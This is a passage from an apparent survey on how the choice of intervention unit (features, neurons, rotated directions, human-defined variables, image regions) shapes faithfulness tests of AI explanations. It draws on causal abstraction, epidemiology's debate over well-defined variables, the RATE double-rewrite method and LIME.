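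The same reasoning applies inside networks, which the formula of Shanklin and colleagues does not cover. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar scheme that specifies the questions an explanation should answer, a class of admissible explanations and a measure of error. The questions can be about what would happen if a researcher changed an internal value, so the scheme covers circuits too. It treats measuring one quantity while making a claim about another as a different kind of failure from statistical error. Miller and colleagues say that researchers should test a circuit specified as a set of edges by ablating edges. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines an explanation as faithful only relative to a stated family of interventions and a tolerance for error.

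### Explanations that do not state a claim

The view works best when an explanation makes an explicit claim. *Why Not?* (2026) describes explanations for mission-planning software whose plans must satisfy a list of constraints. An explanation of why a plan leaves something out cites certain constraints. A tester can force the missing item into the plan and check that the cited constraints together make the problem unsolvable, and that dropping any one of them makes it solvable again. The unit is clear because both the software and the explanation list individual constraints.

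Highlighted text is harder to interpret. Jacovi and Goldberg list eight claims that a highlight could make. For example, the marked words might be enough for the decision, they might include all the information behind it, or the model might have picked them out afterwards as supporting evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg consider six of the eight reasonable, but some of these exclude each other, since a model cannot have selected the words both before and after it decided.

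One of the two readings that Jacovi and Goldberg consider unlikely is that the pattern of marks is enough for the decision, whatever the words are. They examined models that first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. Researchers usually count such highlights as faithful, because the classifier sees only the selected words. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict each model's decision from the positions of the marks, without the words. On a set of news articles, where chance was 25 per cent, it was right 35 to 42 per cent of the time, depending on the model. This does not prove that the models used the positions, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, but it does mean that a highlight can list exactly the words a classifier received and still mislead a reader who takes it as a claim about what those words mean. They advise deciding first how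 readers are expected to interpret the highlight, and then designing the model so that this interpretation is true.

Research on the internal workings of networks has a similar problem. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with what each method could establish. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. A typical paper might show that changing some components alters the output on the tested prompts, and then call those components "the circuit" for the behaviour, although other components might do the same job. The count depends on how annotators interpret verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. They recommend that researchers state exactly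 which quantity a claim is about and which class of interventions would measure it.

An explanation's wording can't determine the unit if it leaves the claim ambiguous. Someone then has to choose a reading, and the result of the test may depend on who chooses and when.

### Claims redrawn after the test

Suppose a bank tells the loan applicant that their finances made no difference. A tester removes the salary, and the rating falls from 7 to 2. The bank replies that it meant the salary and the debt together, and a second test confirms that removing both leaves the rating at 7. The revised claim is true, but the applicant still does not know that removing the debt alone would raise the rating to 12.

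Banks may have a motive to do this. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that when the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests, the provider can choose the explanation method, its settings and its reference data to suit itself. They applied four methods to the same model's prediction for the same person, described by 12 features. SHAP, a widely used method, gave a large share of the credit to the first feature, while DiCE gave the most to the ninth. Bordt and colleagues do not include the unit among the provider's choices, but the freedom to group features after a test would also let the provider choose an explanation that suits it.

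Moving to a coarser unit also makes a test easier to pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that if at least one explanation answers every question correctly, removing questions can never reduce the number of explanations that do. Going from 31 possible removals to 7 removes questions. In the extreme case, the whole application is a single unit and only one removal is possible. The claim that the whole application produced the rating then has a comprehensiveness of 7 and a sufficiency of 0, the same as the explanation that names the job and the repayment record, even though its sufficiency would be perfect for any model.

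One reply is that the explainer should state the claim, including its unit, before the test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) asks for "a stable causal unit", predictable effects of interventions and clear criteria for success or failure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its scheme cannot stop researchers from choosing a task that favours their preferred explanation, but the scheme requires them to report the choice so that readers can treat it as an assumption and not a finding. The paper also recommends pre-registration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before carrying it out. Psychology adopted this practice after many of its published results failed to replicate.

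McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, took a similar approach with small networks trained to track nested brackets. He set four pass marks before the analysis so that a failed claim could not be "silently re-scoped to a weaker form". One required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of replacing single components. When he used one network to predict these effects in others from separate training runs, the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69. He kept the pass mark, reported the failure, looked for a cause and proposed that the networks hold the same information in rotated coordinates.

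The same study also shows a gap in the reply. McCann's original plan specified a quick gradient-based estimate for predicting the effects. In three of the five networks, those predictions correlated negatively with the measurements. He replaced the estimate with a more elaborate one that is mathematically identical to the measured effect, apart from rounding. The correlation within a single network then rose above 0.9995, but, as McCann explains, the test could no longer fail. The unit and the pass mark had stayed the same throughout. An advance statement therefore has to cover the comparisons, the assessment and the combination as well as the unit, and readers have to check that the resulting test could have failed.

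Even a claim stated completely and in advance may not be worth making. A bank could announce beforehand that it will report on each applicant's finances as a whole, honestly pass every test of that claim, and leave the applicant knowing nothing about the debt.

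## The view that explanations at several levels can all be faithful

The bank's statement about the applicant's finances as a whole and a fuller statement about the salary and the debt can both be true. Outside machine learning, people rarely find this puzzling. A programmer may describe a running program as sorting a list, as comparing and swapping neighbouring entries, or as moving charge around a chip. All three descriptions are correct, and they are useful for different problems.

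On this view, a coarse explanation of a network and a fine one can both be faithful, as long as changing something in the explanation has the same effect as changing the corresponding thing in the network. The theory of causal abstraction makes this condition precise. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use it in *Causal Abstraction* to define when a simple algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a complicated model.

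### Matching interventions

In this theory, a causal model is a list of variables with a rule for working out each one from the others. The detailed model, L, is the network itself, and its variables are the inputs, the neurons and the outputs. The simpler model, H, is the explanation, and it has a few variables that a person can name. A map connects the two. One part of the map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the simpler model. The other part, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the simpler model. H is an abstraction of L if

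τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

for every intervention i on the network that has a counterpart in H. A tester can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the simpler model. Both routes must give the same answer.

In the most common version, the map assigns each variable of the simpler model its own non-overlapping group of network variables and leaves out any that remain. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that these groups are needed because two models can agree under every matching intervention without anyone knowing where in the network each variable of the simpler model is located. The groups are intervention units, because a test of the simpler model has to change a whole group at once. Shanklin and colleagues' formula for tests of faithfulness had no term for the intervention unit, but in causal abstraction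 the map supplies that unit.

### A worked example

Suppose a network takes three numbers, x, y and z. It adds x and y, stores the sum in one neuron, and then adds z. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the neuron holds 3 and the output is 6. On the source input (4, 5, 7), the neuron holds 9 and the output is 16. The tester performs an interchange intervention, running the network on the base input but replacing the neuron's value with the 9 from the source run. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.

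| Account of the network | Source's value for the neuron | Predicted output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Adds x and y, then z | 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Adds y and z, then x | 5 + 7 = 12 | 12 + 1 = 13 |
| Adds all three at once | None | None |

The account that places y + z in the neuron fails, even though it gives the right output whenever nobody intervenes. The one-step account has no variable for the neuron, so a tester can't reproduce the swap in it and can intervene only on its inputs. Replacing z with the source's 7, for example, gives 10 in both the account and the network. The one-step account passes every test of this kind and is faithful at its own level. It would also pass for a network that added y and z first, so it is true of more networks and gives less information about this one. The loan formula was also a one-step account, which is why it fitted networks that took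 different steps.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the simpler model give the same output. The correct two-step account scores 100 per cent. The incorrect one is right only when x − z is the same in both inputs, which happens in 6.7 per cent of swaps if the tester draws every number at random from 0 to 9. But if the source had been (4, 5, 6), both accounts would have predicted 12, and a tester who used only such pairs would have given both a perfect score.

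Accuracy therefore depends on which swaps the tester makes. Geiger and colleagues treat accuracy as one of many grades of faithfulness. To define a grade, the tester chooses a measure of similarity between the two models' results, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that combines the similarities into one number. These choices are very similar to the three parts of Shanklin and colleagues' formula.

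### Stacking levels

If one model exactly abstracts a second, and the second exactly abstracts a third, then the first also exactly abstracts the third. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with bubble sort, an algorithm that passes through a list repeatedly, comparing neighbours and swapping them if they are in the wrong order. Their most detailed model has variables for every comparison. Leaving those out gives a model that records only the list after each pass, and merging the passes gives one that turns an unsorted list into a sorted one. Each model is an exact abstraction of the one before. Any map that assigns variables to groups in this way combines three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one.

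Merging variables does not always produce a faithful model. In the loan formula, 4·max(a, b) + 3c + 5p − 5q, we can merge the two sentences about the job into one variable that equals 1 if either is present, and merge the salary and the debt into a finances variable that equals p − q. The result, 4·job + 3c + 5·finances, is exact. But suppose we merge the first job sentence with the salary into a variable that counts how many of the two are present. If the second job sentence is absent, removing the first lowers the score by 4 and removing the salary lowers it by 5, although either removal reduces the count from 2 to 1. The same count can therefore correspond to different scores even when everything else is fixed, so no simpler model that uses this variable can match the network.

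The bank's claim that the finances made no difference is harder to classify. Suppose its variable for finances has only two values, "salary and debt both present" and "both absent". Moving between them never changes the rating, so the claim is exact. The claim fails if the map must also cover an applicant with the salary and no debt, whose rating is higher. Geiger and colleagues build on an earlier definition by Beckers and Halpern, but unlike that definition, theirs allows a map to leave some states of the network without a counterpart. The bank's claim passes under this more permissive definition, so anyone who relies on the result needs to know which states the map leaves out.

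### Units that are spread over many neurons

Because of superposition, a trained network is unlikely to have a neuron that represents only a variable such as x + y. Geiger and colleagues therefore let the tester translate the network into new coordinates before grouping anything. The usual method, distributed alignment search, applies a rotation. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes it, the tester rotates the activations from the base and source runs, copies some of the rotated coordinates from source to base, rotates back and lets the run continue. The tester trains the rotation so that the outputs after swaps match the simpler model's as often as possible.

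A standard test case is hierarchical equality. The network receives two pairs of objects and must answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount that researchers found no groups of whole neurons in a trained network that fitted this algorithm, but that the algorithm did fit after they rotated the activations of one hidden layer.

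Neurons, attention heads and rotated directions all count as units in this theory, and *Causal Abstraction* treats the usefulness of any particular way of dividing a network into units as a hypothesis to test by experiment. This offers a way to accept both circuits for verb agreement, one made of neurons and the other of SAE features. But a high score when everything outside a circuit is ablated doesn't establish that the circuit matches an algorithm. That would require stating an algorithm for each circuit and showing that swapping activations inside the circuit has the effects the algorithm predicts.

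### Proportionality

The idea that causes have a right level of detail is older than this theory. Geiger and colleagues connect the merging of values to a 1992 example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would wrongly suggest that it would have ignored a scarlet one. Yablo's principle of proportionality is that a cause should be neither more nor less specific than its effect requires. "Red" satisfies this principle, while "crimson" is too specific and "coloured" is too general.

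The philosopher James Woodward uses the principle of proportionality to choose between variables. In his account, a cause is something that would change the effect if somebody changed it, so a good description of a cause should include the differences that change the effect and leave out the rest. In the loan example, "the first sentence about the job is present" is too specific, because deleting that sentence changes nothing. "At least one sentence mentions the job" is proportional. "Finances", if it has only the bank's two values, is too general, because it hides the separate effects of the salary and the debt.

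The main objection to proportionality is that the target's crimson color did make the pigeon peck. It is still a cause even if a broader description would have been more informative, so proportionality seems to measure how helpful an explanation is, not whether it is true. People who think that explanations at several levels can be faithful can accept this objection. They already hold that the narrower and broader explanations are both true, and they can use proportionality to choose between them.

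Proportionality also depends on which alternatives are being considered, which is a more awkward problem for them. If the experimenter has only crimson and green targets, every change from crimson stops the pecking, so "crimson" is as proportional as "red". Someone has to decide first which alternatives count. The bank made the same kind of decision when it left out applicants with a salary and no debt.

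### Maps that can match any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation. In principle, any reversible translation of the network's states will do. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the definition almost empty. Their theorem has five conditions:

- It is possible to number the inputs one by one, as with texts and digital images.
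- Different inputs produce different states at every layer of the network.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one state that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a place, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

If all five conditions hold, then for every algorithm that solves the same task as the network, some map makes the algorithm match the network under all interchange interventions. Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable but note that the second and third can fail. They show that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely meet the second condition before training if their numbers have unlimited precision.

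The adding network shows how such a match can arise. As described so far, it stores only x + y and z. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) therefore leave it in the same state, and no map can recover y + z from that state. Now suppose that the network also stores a copy of x that no later step uses. A tester can define a new quantity,

t = (x + y) − x + z,

which always equals y + z, and describe the network's state by t, z and x. The source's value of t is 12. Putting it into the base run while holding z at 3 and x at 1 means setting the neuron for x + y to 12 + 1 − 3 = 10. The network then adds 3 and outputs 13, as the failed account predicted. With this map, that account passes for every pair of inputs, although the network still adds x and y first.

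Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training could find such maps. They compared maps that keep whole neurons as units, maps that rotate the activations, and non-linear maps, for which they used a reversible neural network. They first tested a small three-layer network on hierarchical equality. With rotations, the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results fitted the earlier layers well and the third layer much worse, which might suggest that the network makes the comparisons early on. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly. It even reached over 80 per cent accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

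In the second task, a language model has to complete a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the first or second person named is now giving something away, and the algorithm outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Non-linear maps gave perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size. They also matched the algorithm, less accurately, to the fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which cannot do the task.

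These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes the network solves the task. A model that can't pick the right name has no working method for the algorithm to describe, so the match must come largely from the map, which training adjusted until the outputs matched the algorithm's answers.

### Replies to the theorem

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who showed that on a loose enough definition, ordinary objects run programs that nobody would attribute to them. Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to say that a network implements any algorithm for which a suitable map exists, because the map gives control over the network's output, but they deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation.

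Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a circuit for hierarchical equality that checks whether the first pair matches and, separately, computes the final answer directly from all four objects. A reversible translation turns it into the circuit that compares each pair and then compares the results. Many people would object that the original circuit doesn't really work that way. Geiger, Harding and Icard trace this objection to what we expect from explanations. We usually want to know what a system will do with untried inputs or after more training, and almost never want to explain only a fixed list of outputs from a finished system. For example, an account of how a model decides whether a price lies between two numbers should still hold when the price is in Turkish lira. They cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on such variations.

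An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. The map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences. However, the inputs have to be new in the right respect, because the high accuracies on untrained models also came from sentences that the map had not seen in training.

In the main experiments by Sutter and colleagues, training found good maps for every algorithm except one, which copies the first object before computing the answer. Accuracy for that algorithm stayed near 50 per cent with all three kinds of map, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that Sutter and colleagues found the maps strikingly difficult to learn, but this is true only of that algorithm.

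Another reply is to limit the map. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), for example, considers only invertible linear functions. In Sutter and colleagues' results for the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of training. Before that, the maps' accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps, but they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they too may supply part of the answer.

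The limit is justified only to the extent that networks store information linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, but they cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that do store information non-linearly. A tester can allow more complex maps to cover such cases, but accuracy then rises with the maps' complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance the two.

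Neither reply deals with the adding network. The map that made the incorrect account pass was linear, and the account passed on every possible input, so testing new inputs could not expose it. Allowing only rotations would have blocked that map, but if the network's unused number were x − y instead of x, a rotation would also make the account pass. Researchers disagree about whether swaps that use an idle direction are misleading. A tester could expose the error by deleting the unused number and seeing that the output stays the same. But that test treats the neuron's own value as the unit, so it assumes the first view considered here, that the network itself determines what its units are.

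### Certifying a match from a sample

Even with a fixed map, nobody can try every swap. Researchers usually test a few thousand and report the average, often checking the results as they come in and stopping when the answer looks clear. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to attach a guarantee to such an average. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers and how often each should occur, then samples from them. If each result lies between 0 and 1, and the researcher fixes the number of samples n in advance, then with probability 1 − δ the average is within

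√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true value. For a margin of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence, this requires 738 samples. The formula no longer holds if the researcher keeps checking and stops at a convenient moment. Asiaee therefore recommends intervals that stay valid however often anyone looks, including a kind that narrows quickly when the results vary little.

Asiaee applied the method to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The simpler models kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer, and each test swapped a random selection of the kept units. When each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the best simpler model agreed with the network 99 per cent of the time, and 64 samples were enough to certify an accuracy of at least 90 per cent. When the chance was 50 per cent, the same model agreed only 69 per cent of the time, and none of the 12 simpler models could be certified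 at 90 per cent. The two tests differed only in how many units were swapped together.

Asiaee also tested circuits in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on the task with the two names. Circuits of between 3 and 13 attention heads all restored about 96 or 97 per cent of the model's preference for the right name after a change to the prompt had disrupted it. The smallest circuit could be certified at 95 per cent with 840 samples, and the largest with 357. A researcher can therefore truthfully say that either circuit restores nearly all of the behaviour on these prompts.

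The guarantee covers only the stated average. Asiaee distinguishes reliably estimating a quantity from showing that the simpler model captures the network's causal structure, and the method does only the first. With enough samples, the method could certify the perfect scores that Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps achieved on untrained models.

### What a match leaves open below it

A match at one level also doesn't determine what happens at the level below. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make this point about scientific models and the phenomena they predict. They imagine a diagnostic model built so that its parts and their connections match those of the real process. Such a model can't rely on the patient's position in an X-ray instead of signs of disease. But the design doesn't determine how the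 model carries out each step, so below that level the model and the process may work quite differently while behaving identically. Adding detail to the design moves this gap to a lower level without closing it.

Oh and Jin's reasoning also applies to explanations of networks, though they do not discuss them. "It adds all three numbers" does not specify which two the network adds first, and "it adds x and y, then z" does not specify how it adds x and y. In the loan example, an account may describe the salary's effect on the rating exactly, under every matching intervention, without specifying whether the network obtained the salary from a payslip or inferred it from the applicant's postcode.

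## The view that choosing the unit is a human judgement

An account can describe exactly how the salary affects the rating without specifying what it means to change the salary. Someone testing a real loan model could delete the sentence that states the salary, write in a smaller number, or change the applicant's job from surgeon to porter, which implies a lower salary. Each edit might change the rating by a different amount. The tester has to decide which edit counts as changing the salary before running the experiment.

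According to the fourth view, no formal method can choose the unit. Given a list of well-defined variables, causal methods can work out what follows from changing each one, but they can't supply the list. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, makes this point about causal inference in general. The standard framework defines an effect relative to variables already chosen, and it has no procedure for checking that they are suitable. An intervention unit is a variable of this kind, so on this view people have to choose it by judgement, and others can then inspect and dispute the choice.

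### Does obesity cause death?

The argument comes from epidemiology, where Miguel Hernán holds that "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" is not a good scientific question. A person can lose weight through exercise or liposuction, and the two may affect the risk of death differently even if the resulting weight is the same. The question therefore has no definite answer until someone specifies how the weight changes. Hernán makes the full case in his 2016 article *Does Water Kill?*

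*Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook that Hernán co-wrote, connects this to a condition called consistency, which requires a treated person's observed outcome to equal the outcome that person would have had under the treatment. If someone takes aspirin and dies, for example, their outcome under aspirin is death. Although the condition looks trivially true, it presupposes a detailed description of the treatment. A medical record may show that a patient has a body mass index of 20 without showing how the patient reached it, so "the outcome under an index of 20" could refer to several different outcomes.

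Spirtes and Scheines (2004) work through a similar case with invented numbers in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. In their example, researchers believe that total cholesterol causes heart disease. They do not know that it has two components, LDL, which causes the disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
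| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In the whole population, the probability is about 0.48. Setting total cholesterol to medium could lower it to 0.1 or raise it to 0.8, depending on which component is high. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomised trial would not reveal the ambiguity. If the drug produced each mixture in half the patients, the measured probability would be 0.45, which is wrong for every patient.

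They then change the numbers so that the disease depends only on the total, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 for low, medium and high. Setting the total to medium now gives a probability of 0.3 however it is done. The same manipulation remains ambiguous for a different disease that depends on HDL alone. Whether a variable is well defined therefore depends on the effect being studied, as Dong also emphasises.

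In the loan formula, the count that combined the first job sentence with the salary behaves like total cholesterol in the first version, because its effect depends on which of the two the tester removes. Salary minus debt behaves like total cholesterol in the second version.

### Replies from people who think the choice can be reasoned about

In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), Pearl rejects Hernán's conclusion. In Pearl's theory, the effect of obesity is the effect of an ideal, minimal intervention that sets obesity to a given level and leaves everything else alone. The side effects of diet and exercise therefore don't count as effects of obesity. We can't change the pressure in a tyre without changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of air, but we still say that tyre pressure affects how bumpy a ride is. Pearl adds that, by Hernán's standard, blood pressure would have no well-defined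 effect on any organ.

*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* also objects that conditions such as high blood pressure could no longer count as causes. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* replies that "had there been no obesity" is too vague. People might have lost the weight from their waists or their hips, and the evidence suggests that the consequences would differ. Pearl can answer that obesity should then be a list of measurements, and he does assume one. But his theory takes the list as given, so somebody still has to decide what goes on it.

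A tester can carry out Pearl's ideal intervention inside a network, because software can set one neuron to zero without changing any earlier step. The argument about obesity therefore does little to weaken the claim that zeroing a particular neuron lowers the score by 2 points. It does apply to the claim that the neuron represents truthfulness, because there are many ways to make an answer less truthful and the neuron may respond to only some of them.

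The philosopher James Woodward, who uses proportionality to choose between variables, accepts part of the argument from epidemiology. Dong lists him among those who treat a variable as a cause only if interventions on it are well defined, and notes that this is just one consideration in choosing variables. Researchers can also ask whether they can change each variable while holding the others fixed, and whether its effects stay the same in new circumstances. Once they have chosen an aim, such as predicting the results of interventions, the system determines how well a variable serves that aim. In the first cholesterol example, total cholesterol predicts badly whatever researchers prefer.

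Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, doubts that Woodward's 2003 theory constrains the choice of variables enough. She argues that it either cannot favour coarse explanations over fine ones or systematically favours explanations that are too coarse. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends a result of Spirtes's that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, which suggests that no set is the correct one. For example, the loan rating can be described as depending on salary and debt, or as depending on the difference between them but not on their sum. Eberhardt considers whether a preference for simple systems, or for variables that people can intervene on, would narrow the choice. These preferences conflict in the loan example. The second description is simpler because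 only one of its two variables matters, but an applicant who wants to pay off a debt needs the first, which treats debt as a separate variable.

Data can sometimes reveal a bad variable. In the second cholesterol example, an algorithm that allows for ambiguous manipulations can still work out the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease from the measured correlations. In the first, the same algorithm returns "can't tell". *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) presents another statistical framework that could detect ill-defined variables. Formal methods therefore have some bearing on the choice, but they check variables that somebody has already proposed and measured.

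### Truthfulness and reasoning steps

The ambiguity is worse for many of the properties that language model researchers study. To make an answer more truthful, a tester could correct a false sentence, delete it or add a warning. These edits also change the answer's length, tone and amount of information, so there is no reason to expect them to affect a model in the same way. Similarly, a tester can delete a step of written reasoning, paraphrase it or replace it with a mistake. Deletion tests whether the model's answer depends on the step at all, while paraphrasing tests only whether it depends on the wording.

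David Reber, then a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, described toy experiments in a forum comment. When he held a model's entire written reasoning fixed, changing the input had no direct effect on the final recommendation. He suspected this was because the reasoning already contained the conclusion, and suggested that a finer unit might be necessary. But a finer unit could be a sentence, an inference or a token, and somebody has to look at examples to judge which corresponds to a step.

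Even a very small, exactly defined unit may not be valid for the claim under test. For example, a tester can set InceptionV1's neuron for cats and cars to exactly zero, but that isn't an intervention on "cat". Researchers also restrict maps to linear ones to avoid the trivial matches that Sutter and colleagues found, and people who hold this view see that restriction as the same kind of judgement.

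They would let researchers keep making causal claims, but want them to define each variable in ordinary language, precisely enough for someone else to apply the definition. "Helpfulness" and "helpfulness without exposing the company to legal claims" would then be two variables. A language model can apply the definitions to thousands of texts, and people should read a sample, perhaps a hundred, to check that the labels and the edits match the definitions. Researchers should publish the labelling procedure as well as their code, so that critics can propose a different definition and repeat the work. They follow the example of John Snow, who investigated cholera in London in 1854 by going door to door to find out which company supplied each household's water.

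### Rewriting a text twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to test variables of this kind. The method estimates how much an attribute such as length or positive sentiment changes the score given by a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human preferences. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers would not show this, because long answers may differ from short ones in other ways.

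Their intervention is an instruction to the language model GPT-4o to change the attribute and nothing else. They acknowledge that the instruction partly defines the variable. "More helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" produce different rewrites, so they recommend reading the rewrites and revising the wording until it has the intended effect. Citing Hernán, they say that some ambiguity is unavoidable.

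GPT-4o also makes changes that nobody asked for, such as correcting typing errors. If the tester compares an original with its rewrite, the effect of those corrections gets mixed up with the effect of the attribute. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the text a second time, to restore the attribute, and compare the two rewrites with each other. Let R(y) be the score of answer y, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be rewrites of y with and without the attribute. For each answer, they calculate

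δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)), if y has the attribute

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)), if y lacks it

The estimated effect is the average of δ over all the answers. GPT-4o rewrote both versions in each comparison, so its usual corrections should appear in both and cancel out. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on whether the rewriter is adding or removing the attribute, and they must contribute to the score independently of the attribute.

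The test of the method used an attribute whose true effect was known. This was whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should make almost no difference to a reward model's score. Typing errors were then added only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 after a first rewrite removed the initial vowel and the errors, and −5.6 again after a second rewrite restored the vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of 0. Over the whole set of reviews, the estimates from simple averages and from single rewrites became less accurate as the share of misspelled words rose, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

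The choice of method also changed the results for reward models in actual use. Compared with double rewriting, simple averaging gave much larger estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller estimates for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the much-discussed bias of reward models towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of simple averaging.

Double rewriting removes side effects, but it can't make a vague attribute precise. When GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it produced a question about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". In another sample, it made an answer negative by changing "able to" to "unable to" in a statement about what a criminal-justice degree can do, and the score was 0.070 lower than when it restored the positive version. When it changed "It's great to try" relaxation techniques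 to "It's frustrating to try" them, the difference was only 0.008. The answers differ in other ways, so these two cases don't prove that sentiment is ambiguous. But the criminal-justice edit reversed a factual statement as well as the tone, and the reversal doesn't cancel because it occurs only in the negative version. A person has to read the samples and decide whether such an edit still counts as a change of sentiment.

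### Agreement about a variable and its use by the model

The vowel experiment also shows that agreement on what a variable means is not evidence that a model uses it. Everyone can agree on whether a review begins with a vowel, and the definition takes one line, but the reward model's score barely depends on it.

People who hold this view can accept this. They think that people's agreement makes the question clear and that experiments are how to answer it. An effect of zero is then a real finding, because everybody knows what had no effect. Choosing the question takes judgement, but the measured score can still differ from what the people who chose it expected.

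A nonzero effect is harder to interpret. Suppose helpful rewrites raise a model's score by 2 points on average. The model might respond to helpfulness in general, or it might give 4 extra points for added examples and none for added explanations, with the rewriter using each half the time. The average would then be like the cholesterol trial's 0.45. VanderWeele (2018) calls an intervention ambiguous if different states of the world that fit its description lead to different outcomes. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* applies a similar idea to choosing variables, and counts a variable as good if changing it has the same effect however the change is made at the lower level. A tester could apply this rule by asking for several kinds of helpful rewrite and estimating each effect separately. If the effects differ, the tester has a reason other than taste to divide the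 variable. Defenders of the human-judgement view will rightly reply that someone still had to decide which rewrites counted as helpful, but the experiment has narrowed the choice.

Agreement can also depend on whom researchers ask. The people who rated features for Marks and colleagues all came from one Slack channel, and loan applicants might divide an application differently from the bank's staff. Publishing the definitions lets outsiders object to them, but it doesn't reveal variables that nobody has thought of. People who hold this view accept that every choice of variables leaves most possible explanations untested. The researchers in the cholesterol example could have agreed on every patient's total cholesterol and still missed the cause of the disease, because they did not know there were two kinds to measure.

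## Do verdicts on image explanations change between pixels, regions and objects?

An explanation that gives one score to a whole region of an image can hide the cause of a classifier's output, because the score doesn't show which part of the region mattered. Smaller units are not always safer, since a single pixel rarely affects the output by itself. Several studies show how much the choice of unit matters by running one explanation method on one network and changing only how the image is divided.

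### How LIME builds an explanation

Most of these studies use LIME, which dates from 2016. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, describe its three steps. A segmentation algorithm first divides the image into d regions. LIME then makes many altered copies of the image, masks a random set of regions in each copy with a fixed colour such as black, and records the classifier's score. Finally, it fits a linear model that predicts the score from the regions left visible. Let zᵢ be 1 if region i is visible and 0 if LIME has masked it. The linear model is

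g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

and LIME chooses the weights that minimise

Σ π(z) · (g(z) − f(x_z))²

where x_z is the altered copy, f is the classifier's score, and π(z) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. The weight wᵢ is the importance of region i, and every pixel in the region receives it.

The segmentation therefore limits what LIME can find. Suppose a classifier recognises invoices by a small identification code in the corner of the page. If one region contains both the code and some blank margin, LIME gives both the same weight, however many copies it makes. If the code is spread over three regions and stays legible when one is masked, LIME divides the weight among them and each may look unimportant, as with the two redundant sentences in the loan example.

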